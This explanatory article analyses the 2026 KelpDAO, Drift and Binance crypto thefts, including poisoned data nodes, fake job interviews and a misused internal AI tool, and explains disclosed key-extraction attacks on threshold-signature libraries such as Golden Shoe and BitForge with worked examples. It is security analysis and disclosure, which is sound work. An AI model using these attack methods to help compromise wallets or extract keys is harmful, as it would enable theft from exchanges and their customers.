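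KelpDAO's bridge used LayerZero, a system that carries messages between blockchains, to notify its Ethereum contract when a user handed in rsETH on another chain. Verifiers, which LayerZero calls decentralised verifier networks, read the other chain and sign a statement that the message is genuine. Each application chooses its own verifiers and how many of them must agree.

KelpDAO required one verifier, which LayerZero Labs ran. According to LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (18 May 2026), KelpDAO had earlier required two. The verifier consisted of several servers, each of which read the other chain and signed with its own key, and the contract on Ethereum checked that enough of them had signed. But the servers got their information from the same set of data nodes, the machines that supply a blockchain's contents on request.

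The thieves went after those nodes:

1. On 6 March they tricked a LayerZero developer into copying a malicious code repository, which installed two backdoors on the developer's Mac. The security software on the machine did not detect them.
2. They stole the developer's session keys, which let them in even though LayerZero required multi-factor authentication. From 30 March they used the keys to explore the company's cloud systems.
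3. Between 16 and 18 April they inserted code into the memory of two data nodes in two regions. The altered nodes gave false answers to the verifier and correct ones to LayerZero's monitoring tools.
4. On 18 April they flooded the outside data nodes that the verifier also used, so that it could not reach them. Its software then relied on the two altered nodes alone.
5. At 17:35 UTC the verifier's servers signed the forged message, and the contract on Ethereum released 116,500 rsETH.

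All the signatures were valid, and LayerZero found no sign that anyone had copied a key. The verifier waited for the other chain to confirm a transfer before signing, but the false data showed the transfer as confirmed.

The two altered nodes were not really separate, because one developer's stolen session keys gave access to both, according to the later report. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), issued the day after the theft, had called them independent, on separate clusters with no direct connection. The statement also credited strict access limits with keeping the thieves out of the verifier itself. But the changes listed in the later report include removing the equivalent of administrator access to the data nodes from developers' credentials, which implies that they had it before.

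The outside nodes could have exposed the false data, since they would have shown no such transfer. LayerZero had included them for redundancy, so that the verifier could keep working if some nodes failed, and its software continued without them when they stopped responding. If the verifier had stopped signing whenever the outside nodes were unreachable, the flood of traffic would have halted the bridge and prevented the theft. However, that rule would also have let anyone able to overwhelm the outside nodes block withdrawals. LayerZero now requires several independent sources to agree before its verifier signs.

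There may also have been time for an alarm. According to the May report, the flood began 65 minutes before the theft. According to the April statement, it began at 10:20 a.m. Pacific time (17:20 UTC), only 15 minutes before.

### Persuaded people and deceived machines

At both companies the signers approved something false, but different checks would have caught it. At Drift, the payload transferred administrative control, which a member could have seen by decoding it on a separate, clean device. At KelpDAO, the payload matched everything the servers had been given. Comparing hashes, which would have exposed the Bybit fraud, would have found nothing wrong, because nobody had changed the message between its preparation and its signature. The servers could have detected the forgery only by checking what they had been given against a source the thieves did not control.

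Extra human signers and extra verifier programs also add different amounts of protection. A thief who needs three people instead of two has to deceive one more person, who might ask an awkward question. This makes the theft harder, but by less than the independence formula suggests, because the false trading firm dealt with several Drift contributors at once. Identical programs reading the same data give the same answer, so a second verifier for KelpDAO would have added protection only if it used different data nodes.

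| | Drift | KelpDAO |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals required | 2 of 5 people | 1 verifier, made up of several servers |
| What the thieves corrupted | The signers' understanding of what they signed, or their devices | The data that the servers read |
| Would checking the payload have worked? | Yes, on a clean device | No |
| Would a delay have helped? | Yes, if it began when the approvals became public | Yes, if someone used it to compare the two chains through sound nodes |

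### Who chose a single verifier

LayerZero at first blamed KelpDAO. In an April statement, it called the theft "a direct consequence of their single-DVN setup" and said KelpDAO had chosen that setup despite advice to use several verifiers. ForkLog reported that critics answered that a single verifier was effectively the standard recommendation for new applications. ForkLog also cited the data firm Dune, which found that about 47% of LayerZero applications used a similar setup at the time.

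Both positions have some support. If KelpDAO went from two verifiers to one, as LayerZero says, then KelpDAO did more than accept a setting it was given. LayerZero has not published the date of that change or any reason for it. It says that an ordinary account with a single key, not a multisig contract, controlled the setting, so one signature could reduce the number of verifiers. LayerZero now advises applications to put that control under a multisig.

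LayerZero's verifier signed for KelpDAO under a configuration that LayerZero could read on the public ledger and considered unsafe. The verifier now refuses to sign when it is the only one required, and nothing in the report suggests that it could not have done so earlier. LayerZero also plans to raise the default to three required verifiers. About half of the applications did not follow the advice, so it was a weak safeguard for sums of this size.

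In May LayerZero apologised for its handling of the aftermath and admitted that it should not have let its verifier act alone for high-value transactions, according to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response*. The company still maintains that the protocol worked as designed, which is true in the narrow sense that the contracts enforced the rule KelpDAO had set.

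### Attribution and recoveries

Investigators link both thefts to North Korea, but probably to different groups. In April, Drift said with "medium-high confidence" that it was robbed by the group behind the Radiant Capital theft, which Mandiant calls UNC4736. In June, Drift (2026) reported that Mandiant had "conclusively" attributed the attack to UNC6862, a group with direct ties to other state-sponsored groups. Drift did not say whether UNC6862 includes any of the people who robbed Radiant.

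Mandiant and the security firm CrowdStrike had high confidence that North Korea was responsible for the KelpDAO theft, and medium confidence that the group was UNC4899, also called TraderTraitor, which was blamed for the Bybit theft. The summary of LayerZero's report omits the medium confidence rating. Two independent researchers also named UNC4899, after tracing the thieves' starting funds to addresses linked to the group's earlier payments.

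Drift's users have got back very little. In The Block's *Drift says $280M exploit tied to 'sophisticated' admin takeover*, the investigator known as ZachXBT said that more than $230 million in USDC had crossed from Solana to Ethereum through a system run by Circle, which issues USDC. He said Circle had six hours to freeze it. Drift lists only $71 million of USDC among the stolen assets, so the thieves must have bought most of the USDC that crossed with other tokens. Circle's system froze about $3.4 million. Wormhole, another bridge, held two transfers until late July under its own delay rule. They were worth about $5.3 million at the prices in Drift's loss table.

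By 30 September about $9.2 million was frozen, according to The Block's *Drift opens exploit recovery claims with initial payouts of just over 1%* (2026). Three of the thieves' wallets still held 107,165 ether, worth nearly $286 million, and a fourth had sent 23,094 ether through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where funds came from. Drift, now called Velocity, has given each victim one recovery token per dollar lost. In early October a token could be redeemed for about one cent. Holders who wait may get more, because the exchange has promised the recovery pool most of its net revenue, though that share came to only $31 on the first day. The stablecoin issuer Tether has also committed up to $127.5 million to the relaunch and to repaying users.

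LayerZero's report says that the tracing firm zeroShadow was helping to seize the assets stolen from KelpDAO, but gives no amount recovered.

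## Binance, October 2026: the signing system obeyed an intruder

On the evening of 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion in digital assets from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The loss was about four times Bybit's. At Bybit and Drift, people had approved transactions they misunderstood. Binance's hot wallets pay customers automatically, so the thieves had nobody to deceive at the moment of signing. They needed to be able to request signatures from inside Binance's network, and they had been working towards that since June.

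Binance described the campaign in an initial report on 3 November, which Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) quotes at length. Outside estimates of the loss are close to Binance's. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* (2026), the analytics firm TRM Labs counted $6.36 billion across ten blockchains, and its competitor Elliptic counted $6.43 billion across eleven. The Block's *Binance* (2026) estimates the loss at about 4.4% of the exchange's holdings, small enough for Binance to absorb.

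### From a tampered download to the wallet team

In June an engineer on the Wallet DevOps team, which deploys and runs Binance's wallet software, was looking for a popular AI coding tool and ended up with a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software on Macs. A person familiar with the incident said the attackers had advertised the copy so that it appeared above the real one in a search engine's results, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026).

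Binance's security team noticed the problem, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned his role and the names of his colleagues on the wallet team, so they still knew whom to target after the stolen passwords stopped working.

In September they approached a second engineer, whose profile on a real job-hunting site mentioned Binance. A supposed project director arranged two interviews. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* reports that in the first, a supposed HR representative shared a social media account with personal photos and videos to build trust. In the second, the engineer spoke to the "CEO" of a company that did not exist. Near the end he was told to download a coding assignment, which he did on his work computer.

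The assignment ran malicious code during setup. The code replaced pyenv, a tool that manages versions of Python, with a malicious copy that let the attackers run commands on the machine. Binance's security software did not detect it.

Binance called this "zero-day" malware, but "zero-day" normally describes a flaw that a program's maker does not yet know about. Will Dormann, a vulnerability analyst, objected that two employees had simply been talked into running malicious programs that the company's protection did not recognise. The attackers did not need a software flaw at this stage, so prompt updates would not have kept them out.

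On 20 October the attackers used the second engineer's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two more machines, one belonging to the DevOps engineer from June and the other to a software engineer who worked on wallets. Help Net Security does not explain how the AI tool gave them that control. Such tools often have permission to read files or run commands for employees, and if this one did, the attackers could have used it to move between computers. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, so it evidently thought the tool had allowed too much.

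The attackers found a token on the DevOps engineer's computer that let them deploy containers. A container is a packaged program that a company's servers can run, so the token allowed them to start their own program among Binance's internal services. On 29 October they logged in to the wallet engineer's computer, used the DevOps engineer's stolen credentials to deploy a container, and ran the script that began the theft. This suggests that neither the wallet engineer's computer nor the DevOps engineer's credentials would have been enough alone. If so, Binance had separated the two engineers' access, but the same attackers had already taken over both computers.

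### Twenty minutes on 29 October

Starting on 28 October, the attackers funded a new Ethereum wallet with three withdrawals of 0.1 ether from Tornado Cash, a service that hides where funds came from and that the Drift thieves also used. They wrote a sweeper, a contract that empties an account in bulk, in about 130 lines of code and made it accept commands only from that wallet. They tried a first version on two wallets and rehearsed the final one on a third about four hours before the theft. Anyone could have seen these tests on the public ledger, but nothing in them pointed to Binance.

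The table combines times from Crypto Valley Journal, Infosecurity Magazine and Finance.ua's *Binance опублікувала попередній звіт щодо пограбування*. The second row assumes that Binance gave that time in UTC, as it did for the transfers.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 16:00 | The attackers place the sweeper contract on Ethereum |
| 17:15 to 19:56 | They log in to the wallet engineer's computer, deploy the container and run the script |
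| 20:05 to 20:09 | Five hot wallets send 233.46 million XRP, worth about $296 million, to one address |
| Shortly after 20:10 | Hot wallets on Solana and Optimism send about 970,500 SOL and 44.2 million OP |
| 20:20 | The bitcoin hot wallet sends 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $1.47 billion; the Tron wallet loses 612.7 million USDT within two minutes |
| 20:24 | The sweeper starts to empty an Ethereum hot wallet |
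| About 23:05 | A second wave of transfers leaves wallets on Avalanche and Polygon |
| 23:56 | The last unauthorised transfer, of 2,961.9 ether, is final |
| 00:10, 30 October | Binance cancels the sweeper's power over the wallet |

The intruder drained each of the five XRP wallets to the minimum balance that the XRP blockchain requires. Binance received an internal alert about the large transfers at about the time the bitcoin left. Most of the loss occurred within the first 20 minutes, so an alert that people had to investigate could not have prevented much of it.

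### Why shares of a key would not have helped

The Tribune's *Binance reveals fake recruitment interviews, compromised AI tool used* quotes Binance as writing that the attackers had used its signing service "to initiate transactions outside the normal withdrawal process". The reported findings concern the service that requested the signatures, and they hold however Binance stored the keys. Splitting each key into MPC shares would not have changed the requests.

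Suppose an exchange divides a hot wallet's key among five servers and needs three of them to sign. For each withdrawal, the signing service sends the servers the hash of the payment. Each server confirms that the request came from the service, computes its part of the signature and sends it back, and the service combines the parts. No server can check whether a customer asked for the payment, because its only information comes from the service. An intruder who can submit requests to the service can therefore get three servers to sign as easily as one, and could get all nine if the rule required nine of nine.

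Access to the signing service therefore exposes every share at once. In the earlier calculation, single events of this kind accounted for nearly all the risk to the 5-of-9 wallet. KelpDAO's verifier had a similar weakness because its servers held separate keys but relied on the same data nodes.

The split does protect against copying. If no machine ever holds the whole key, an intruder on one machine cannot take it and has to keep sending requests through the exchange's own systems. Closing that access stops new signatures, whereas a thief with a copied key can go on signing until the owner has moved all the money. At Binance this protection helped less than it might have, because most of the money had gone before anyone closed the access and some of the signatures the attackers had obtained had lasting effects.

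### Limits in the application and limits in the signer

An exchange can enforce spending rules in the application that requests a payment or in the system that signs it. In the first case, the withdrawal software checks the rules, and the signing service signs without checking them again. In the second, the signer checks the rules itself and rejects any payment that breaks them, whichever program sent it.

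According to Crypto Valley Journal, signing infrastructure normally checks requests against internal policies before it signs. Binance described the transactions as outside the normal withdrawal process, which suggests that its checks were instead in the withdrawal software, so an intruder could skip them by bypassing that software. The transfers also suggest this, because a signer with a sensible limit of its own would not have released 18,270 bitcoin to a new address in one payment. Binance has since said that it strengthened the risk controls in its wallet services, but not where the old ones were.

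| Where the limit is enforced | What an intruder who can send requests to the signing service must do |
|---|---|
| In the withdrawal application | Send requests directly to the service |
| In the signing service | Stay under the limit, or change the service's code or settings |
| In each server that holds a key share, under separate administrators | Stay under the limit, or break into as many servers as the threshold requires |

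The second row depends on how well the signing service's code is protected. The attackers at Binance had permission to deploy software, and if that permission had covered the signing service, they could have replaced a limit as well as bypassed it. Splitting a key becomes useful again in the third row, because a server that applies its own rules adds protection that a server signing on request does not, provided that no single set of credentials can change the rules on every server.

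Even a loose limit would have reduced the loss. When Binance reopened withdrawals, customers took out $4.65 billion in the first 9.5 hours, according to The Block, or about $490 million an hour. A signer that capped total withdrawals across all wallets and blockchains at that rate would have met the demand of an exceptional day. It would have released about $160 million in the 20 minutes in which the thieves took most of the $6.34 billion. Even if they had kept withdrawing at the maximum rate until 23:56, they would have taken about $1.9 billion. The drawback is that a thief who uses up the cap also blocks customers' withdrawals until someone intervenes.

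A cap on amounts would not have stopped the thieves' method on Ethereum, because the message they got signed there moved no money. The transaction that replaced the rules of Bybit's wallet also had an amount of zero. To stop such a message, a signer must recognise the kind of instruction and refuse any kind the wallet does not need. A machine that signs hashes on request cannot do this, because a hash reveals nothing about the data behind it, so the machine is signing blind, just like a person with an unreadable screen.

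### Fifty authorisations for one wallet

An ordinary Ethereum account, which a private key controls, traditionally held money but no code. EIP-7702, a 2025 change to Ethereum's rules, lets such an account run a smart contract's code. People use it, for example, to combine several payments in one transaction or to let someone else pay the network fee.

The delegation works in four steps:

1. The account's key signs an authorisation that names a contract, a blockchain and the current value of the account's nonce, a counter that goes up with each transaction the account sends.
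2. Anyone can submit the signed authorisation to Ethereum, and the submitter pays the fee.
3. If the nonce matches, Ethereum stores a pointer to the contract in the account.
4. From then on, a call to the account runs the contract's code with power over the account's ether and tokens. The pointer stays until the key signs another authorisation.

The attackers had the signing service produce authorisations that delegated a hot wallet labelled Binance 14 to their sweeper contract. The wallet then ran the thieves' code, as Bybit's had done. Unlike Bybit's owners, who lost control of their wallet, Binance could still use its key to cancel the delegation, because an ordinary account's key keeps its authority.

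The attackers prepared 50 authorisations because each was valid for only one value of the wallet's nonce, a counter that rose with every payment. Binance 14 was making frequent payments to customers, so the counter could pass that value before the authorisation reached the ledger. Protos' *How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum* and TRM both say the attackers covered a range of values for this reason. If the counter stood at 1,000 when they began and 20 payments went out before the authorisations reached the ledger, the one for 1,000 would fail, but a batch covering 1,000 to 1,049 would include one for 1,020. Ethereum skips the authorisations that do not match and applies the one that does.

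According to Finance.ua, Binance's report described the batch differently, as 50 signing transactions meant to manipulate the wallet's counter. The two descriptions may refer to the same thing. Each authorisation that Ethereum accepts also raises the counter by one, so if the values were consecutive, the rest of the batch would have gone through one after another.

The attackers did not need the delegation. Protos calls it mainly a convenience, since they could already get the wallet's signature on anything. They emptied another Ethereum hot wallet, Binance 16, with ordinary transfers, and did the same on Base, Optimism, Arbitrum, Avalanche and Polygon, which use the same kind of accounts. But each ordinary transfer needs a new signature, while the sweeper could take ether and many kinds of token on a command from the attackers' own wallet. It could keep doing this after Binance had shut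 the attackers out of the signing service.

### Four hours to stop the transfers

Suspending withdrawals stopped Binance's own software from sending payments, but the delegation was already on Ethereum's ledger and did not need that software. Finance.ua reports that even switching off the hot-wallet services left the delegation in force. Elliptic found that the thieves repeatedly swept new deposits. An exchange can ask customers to stop sending money, but it cannot block payments to an Ethereum address.

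To cancel the delegation, Binance had to remove the pointer by signing a new authorisation that named the zero address, which belongs to nobody. Binance said it had no procedure for this and had to develop one during the theft. It completed the cancellation at 00:10 UTC, three hours and 46 minutes after the sweep began. Help Net Security reports that one transaction already sent to the network went through after the cancellation, but according to the times in Finance.ua, the last transfer came 14 minutes before the cancellation.

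Splitting the key could lengthen such a delay. With a single key in an offline device, an engineer could load it into standard Ethereum software and sign the cancellation in minutes. With MPC shares nobody can do this, because no one has the whole key. The request has to go through the servers that hold the shares, and normally through the signing service in front of them, which Binance was trying to take back from the intruder. The servers had just signed 50 authorisations for the attackers, so they could clearly have signed one more. Binance needed a safe way to send them the request, and an exchange can build and rehearse that before a theft.

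The delegation does not explain the second wave at about 23:05. Those transfers left wallets on Avalanche and Polygon, where Protos found only ordinary signed payments. Either the signing service was still signing transactions for the attackers three hours after the first theft, or they had collected and stored these signatures earlier, as the Drift thieves did. In the second case, suspending withdrawals could have helped them, because a wallet's transaction counter stops rising when it stops sending customers' withdrawals, and a transaction signed in advance then stays valid.

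### No sign of a copied key

Binance said in an early statement, quoted in Business Today's *Binance confirms $2.54 billion frozen amid potential crypto heist*, that it had found no evidence that anyone had leaked a wallet's private key. Nobody can confirm this from the ledger. Protos wrote that the attacker "was able to sign with the Binance 14 key", which would be true whether the thief had copied the key or made Binance's service use it.

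TRM concluded that the hot-wallet signing system itself had signed for the attackers. An EIP-7702 authorisation alone could have resulted from phishing, but the attackers also drained nine other blockchains with ordinary signed transfers. Elliptic noted that the wallet Binance 16, which sent $174 million straight to the attackers, has its own key. To do all this, a thief would have had to either copy many keys or reach the one system that could use them.

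This evidence is stronger against the theft of a single key than against the theft of a whole store of keys. The way the theft ended is more helpful, because anyone with a copy of Binance 14's key could have signed a new delegation minutes after Binance cancelled the old one, and Binance reports no unauthorised transfers since. The stolen deployment token and the container are also consistent with a thief who was requesting signatures. Together, these points make Binance's account more likely, although Binance made its statement about private keys within a day or so of the theft, before its investigators had traced the break-in.

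Binance first traced the break-in to a DevOps engineer's laptop, from which the attackers had reached a service container. On 30 October it said there had been other points of entry too, and its report four days later described three engineers' computers and the AI tool.

### The FBI's attribution and the Bitget theft

On 31 October the FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, the North Korean group it also blames for the Bybit theft. The bureau said it had seen members of the group converting the stolen assets into ether, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). North Korea rejected the claim, and The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that the sister of the country's leader, Kim Jong-un, called it a "grave political provocation".

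TRM, Elliptic and Chainalysis also attributed the theft to North Korean hackers, and TRM specifically named the group behind the Bybit theft. TRM's reasons include the funding through Tornado Cash, the preparation far in advance and the use of signatures obtained beforehand. These methods are publicly known and another group could copy them, so they are weaker evidence than what the FBI says it observed. The fake interview also fits, but so many North Korean operations have used one that it does little to identify a particular group.

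Investigators also attributed a September 2026 theft from Bitget, another exchange, to North Korean hackers. Chainalysis found links on the public ledger between the proceeds of the two thefts. According to The Block, Elliptic cautioned that the overlap involved only a small part of the Binance money and did not prove that the same attackers were responsible. The caution is reasonable because separate groups can use the same launderers, who may move funds from unrelated thefts through the same addresses.

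Bitget took about four days to reopen bitcoin withdrawals and eight to restore all assets. Binance began reopening withdrawals in stages on 1 November, three days after a much larger theft. Financial Watch's *Binance CEO Teng Apologises for $6.3 Billion October Hack* (2026) dates the resumption of withdrawals to 26 November, with some blockchains still unavailable.

### Money frozen but not yet returned

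According to Binance's report, about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the loss, was frozen or intercepted. At Bybit, about 5% was recovered or frozen. The difference is largely because most of Bybit's loss was ether, while much of Binance's was in stablecoins such as USDT, which their issuers can freeze. Tether, Circle and others froze close to $3 billion within the first day.

The thieves rushed to convert the stablecoins before the issuers could freeze them. They exchanged $325 million in stablecoins for $285 million in ether in nearly 20 minutes, accepting prices as much as 26% below the market in some trades. They also deposited $59.9 million of stolen USDT with the lending service Aave as collateral and borrowed 19,762 ether against it. They did not need to repay the loan, because they could keep the ether and leave Aave with the USDT.

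Frozen assets still have to go through the courts before anyone can return them. The US Justice Department said in November that more than $2.7 billion was frozen and that it had court authority to seize or block more than $1.2 billion of it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Майже половину активів, викрадених під час хакерської атаки на Binance, вдалося заморозити*. On 18 November a court in Abu Dhabi's financial district issued a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion against the unidentified thieves. InfoCity's *Binance получила постановление суда ADGM для содействия возврату активов* (2026) reports that Binance can serve the order through the blockchain. It also reports that companies will receive updates to a list of 26,000 wallet addresses that hold stolen assets, which changes because the thieves keep moving the money.

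Binance covered its customers' losses from company and emergency funds. In early December its protection fund for users held $500 million, half its target.

### What Binance has kept back

Binance did not name the AI coding tool that the first engineer was looking for or the search engine that led him to the tampered copy. It also said it would keep some of its new security measures private so that attackers could not use the information. Withholding the security measures is easier to defend than withholding the names. Other companies' engineers use the same search engines and coding tools, and naming a tool that attackers have already imitated would help those companies more than it would help the attackers.

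The report covers a narrower campaign than the one described by Binance's co-founder, Changpeng Zhao. He wrote on X that public explanations simplified an attack that seemed to have lasted many months or longer and to have targeted hundreds of employees and systems, compromising a few. He called some of the details embarrassing and said that serious security failures had occurred. Binance said it had detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean attacks during 2026. Neither statement shows how many of those attempts were part of the operation that succeeded.

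Binance called its findings preliminary and promised independent review. Richard Teng, its co-chief executive, said in an interview published on 2 December that the company had hired outside security firms to audit its systems. Financial Watch reports that Binance has not said when the firms will finish.

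## Flaws disclosed in threshold-signature libraries

An MPC wallet's protection against a copied key depends on the software library that lets the parties sign together. Since 2020, researchers have repeatedly found libraries in which one dishonest party could recover the whole key, in some cases after a single signature. Faults in the software that enforces a quorum also caused the losses at Parity, THORChain and Chainflip. In most of the cases below, however, researchers warned the vendors privately before publishing.

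### Why an ECDSA signature is hard to split

Bitcoin and Ethereum rely on a signature method called ECDSA (Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm). To sign, a wallet picks a fresh secret number k, called the nonce, and derives a public number r from it. (This nonce is unrelated to the account nonces in the Drift and Binance thefts.) The other half of the signature is

s = k⁻¹ · (h + r·x) mod q

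Here x is the private key, h is the hash of the payload and q is a fixed prime about 256 bits long. "Mod q" means taking the remainder after division by q, and k⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 mod q when multiplied by k. Because r, s and h are public, anyone who learns the nonce k can solve the equation for x. The parties therefore have to split both the key and the nonce, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Threshold Signatures* (2023) points out.

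Schnorr signatures, which Bitcoin has accepted since 2021, use the formula s = k + e·x, where e is public. This sum is easy to split among several parties. In outline, each party multiplies its share of x by e and adds its share of k, and the results add up to the signature.

ECDSA needs a product of two secrets instead. Suppose A and B hold shares a₁ and a₂ of one secret and x₁ and x₂ of another. The product is

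(a₁ + a₂)(x₁ + x₂) = a₁x₁ + a₁x₂ + a₂x₁ + a₂x₂

A can compute the first term alone, and B can compute the last alone. Each middle term is the product of one of A's secrets and one of B's, and neither party may reveal its secret to the other.

Rosario Gennaro and Steven Goldfeder published two widely used solutions, GG18 and GG20, in 2018 and 2020. The parties share an extra random number γ and compute the products kγ and γx in split form. They then reveal kγ, which says nothing about k because γ is random, and divide by it:

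γ(h + r·x) / (kγ) = k⁻¹ · (h + r·x)

The γ cancels, so the parties get the signature without ever inverting a secret that they share. They still have to compute the mixed terms, and for that they use Paillier encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Suppose A holds 6 and B holds 7:

1. A encrypts 6 so that only A can decrypt it, and sends the result to B.
2. B multiplies the encrypted number by 7 and subtracts a random mask, say 25, without decrypting anything. B returns an encryption of 17.
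3. A decrypts 17, and B keeps 25. The two numbers add up to 42, which is 6 × 7.

The two parties now hold shares of a sum instead of a product, and neither has seen the other's number. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues explain in *New Key Extraction Attacks on Threshold ECDSA Implementations* that every pair of signers performs this conversion four times for each signature, and a leak of either party's inputs leads to the private key.

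Lindell17, a 2017 protocol for two parties, uses Paillier encryption differently. When the parties create the key, B gives A a copy of B's key share, encrypted so that only B can decrypt it. To sign, A combines that copy with A's own share and sends B an encrypted, partial signature. B decrypts and completes the signature, then checks that it is valid.

### What each party has to prove

Paillier arithmetic also uses remainders, but after division by N, a number of about 2,048 bits that its owner makes by multiplying two secret primes. Honest parties multiply numbers of about 256 bits, so the product stays far below N and is exact. A dishonest party could instead encrypt a number so large that the product exceeds N, and the remainder could then reveal part of the other party's secret.

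The protocols guard against this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about a secret is true without revealing the secret. A range proof shows that an encrypted number is small enough. The party that will check the proof supplies an extra modulus and two numbers, h₁ and h₂, which the other party uses to build it. A dishonest checker could choose these values so that the proof leaks the secret, so the checker has to prove that they are well formed. Each party should also prove that its Paillier modulus N is the product of exactly two large primes. Apart from some faults in how the parties handled errors, the disclosures of 2020 to 2023 concerned libraries or protocols that omitted or weakened one of these proofs.

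### The library attacks of 2020

*Attacking Threshold Wallets* (Aumasson and Shlomovits, 2021) describes several attacks that the two worked out in 2020. One of them, called Forget-and-Forgive, sabotages re-sharing, in which the parties replace their shares. A member who receives valid data overwrites the old share, while one who receives invalid data stops and keeps it. The affected library did not make members wait for everyone to succeed before overwriting their old shares.

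In a 3-of-5 wallet, one dishonest member can send valid data to two colleagues and invalid data to the other two while the group is replacing its key shares. Two honest members then have new shares and two have old ones, and old and new shares don't combine. The dishonest member has one of each and can complete either quorum, so nobody can sign without that person. Aumasson and Shlomovits listed locked funds, lost funds and extortion among the possible results. In some cases, an outsider able to corrupt messages on the network could do the same damage.

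The library's developers added a final round in which each member waits for an acknowledgement from all the others before saving anything. But according to mpcsec, an anonymous online catalogue of such bugs, the audit firm Kudelski Security warned ING Bank that the extra round could make matters worse if a dishonest member can send different acknowledgements to different members.

Another attack, Golden Shoe, gave one party the whole key. The library let the checker of a range proof supply the modulus and the numbers h₁ and h₂, but the party building the proof did not test them. That party computes

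z = h₁ˣ · h₂^ρ mod N

where x is the secret and ρ is a random number that hides it. If the checker has set h₂ to 1, the second factor is always 1 and hides nothing. The checker can also choose a modulus that makes x easy to work out from what is left. A dishonest party had to take part in creating the key and then in one signature, after which it knew every signer's share. The signature was valid, so the others had no reason to suspect anything.

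Aumasson and Shlomovits compared the mistake to a web application's failure to check its users' input. The fix was to make the checker prove that the numbers were well formed. mpcsec identifies the library as tss-lib, which Binance's blockchain project publishes and many other projects have copied.

### Alpha-Rays, 2021

Range proofs take a lot of computation. Gennaro and Goldfeder had suggested that the parties could probably skip one of them because the leaked information would be too slight to use. In December 2021, Dmytro Tymokhanov and Omer Shlomovits showed that an attacker could use it. *Alpha-Rays* (2021) also describes their faster attack on libraries that used the full protocol but left out one check. In both cases, a single compromised signer could recover everyone's shares after a few attempted signatures.

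Ledger described this as a complete break of GG18 and GG20. *Practical Key-Extraction Attacks in Leading MPC Wallets* (Makriyannis, Yomtov and Galansky, 2024) was more precise, classifying part of the work as attacks on implementations and noting that the rest applied to a lightweight, experimental variant of GG18. Ledger sells hardware wallets, which compete with MPC wallets, but it was right that a customer of an affected product could lose everything either way.

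The fix restored the missing proof and check. Ledger also advised owners to create new keys and move their funds, because a small group had known about the flaws for a couple of months and nobody could tell whether anyone had already exploited them. Re-sharing would not be enough, since it keeps the same key.

### BitForge, 2023: a share recovered from its remainders

In August 2023 Fireblocks, a company that sells MPC custody software, published a set of flaws it called BitForge. In the threshold-signature protocols GG18 and GG20, the parties never checked that each other's Paillier modulus N had only large factors. A dishonest party could build N from sixteen small primes and one large one, then use it to learn the remainder when another party's key share is divided by each small prime.

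For example, suppose B's share is 58 and A's modulus is 105, which is 3 × 5 × 7. A should encrypt and send a small random number, but uses 35, which is 105 ÷ 3. B multiplies 58 by 35 and gets 2,030, which leaves a remainder of 35 when divided by 105. That is 1 × 35, and the 1 is the remainder when B's share is divided by 3. If A uses 21, the result is 63, or 3 × 21, so the share leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. If A uses 15, the result is 30, or 2 × 15, so the share leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

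A now knows that the share leaves 1, 3 and 2 on division by 3, 5 and 7. Below 105, there are 35 numbers that leave 1 on division by 3. Seven of them also leave 3 on division by 5: 13, 28, 43, 58, 73, 88 and 103. Only 58 leaves 2 on division by 7. There is also a direct formula, an instance of the Chinese remainder theorem:

1 × 70 + 3 × 21 + 2 × 15 = 163, and 163 − 105 = 58

It works because 70 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 5 or 7, while 21 and 15 do the same for 5 and 7 respectively. In the real attack the small primes are about 16 bits long, so sixteen remainders are enough to determine a 256-bit share.

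B's random mask prevents this only if it is drawn from a large enough range. If B subtracts a mask of 4, A receives 31, 59 and 26 instead of 35, 63 and 30. A can round these to the nearest multiples of 35, 21 and 15 and still recover 1, 3 and 2. If B picks the mask at random from the whole range of 0 to 104, every answer is equally likely and A learns nothing.

The original GG18 and GG20 papers used a mask as large as N. Gennaro and Goldfeder reduced it in 2021 to close a different leak, which Makriyannis and colleagues describe as largely theoretical. The smaller mask made the attack possible in sixteen signatures, regardless of the number of honest parties.

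In most libraries, which had kept the large mask, a dishonest party has to guess a remainder, adjust its messages accordingly and see whether the signature comes out valid, which happens only if the guess was right. Makriyannis and colleagues estimated that this takes about a million signatures for each honest party, while Fireblocks gave a range from 200,000 to a billion. The billion applied to libraries that already rejected factors below about 4,000, which forced the attacker to use larger primes and guess among more remainders. At one signature a second, a billion would take about 32 years. A million would take less than two weeks, but would produce a very large number of failed signatures that someone ought to notice. The Apache Milagro library, by contrast, used a mask so small that an attacker could recover the key from the record of an ordinary signing session, without sending anything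 malicious.

The range proof should have caught A sending 35 instead of a small number. But when N has small factors, some random challenges let a false proof pass, and they come up often enough that the attacker can keep trying until one does.

### Lindell17, BitGo and the signatures needed

Lindell17 wallets, in which two parties A and B sign together, were vulnerable because they kept signing after a failed signature. A can prepare the half-finished signature so that the finished one is valid only if a particular bit of B's key share is 0. When B reports success or failure, A learns that bit, and after 256 signatures A has the entire share. Lindell had foreseen the danger and specified that the parties must stop signing after a failure. Makriyannis and colleagues found no implementation that was safe from the attack.

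BitGo, a large custodian, had written its own protocol, which resembled GG18 without any zero-knowledge proofs. An attacker needed only one signature to extract the private key. Fireblocks told BitGo about the flaw in December 2022 and published it in March 2023, before the BitForge announcement.

| Target | Signatures one dishonest party needed | Did signatures fail during the attack? |
|---|---|---|
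| BitGo's own protocol | 1 | No |
| GG18 and GG20 with the smaller mask of 2021 | 16 | No |
| Lindell17 as vendors had implemented it | 256 | Yes |
| GG18 and GG20 with the original mask | About 1 million per honest party; 200,000 to 1 billion in different libraries | Yes |

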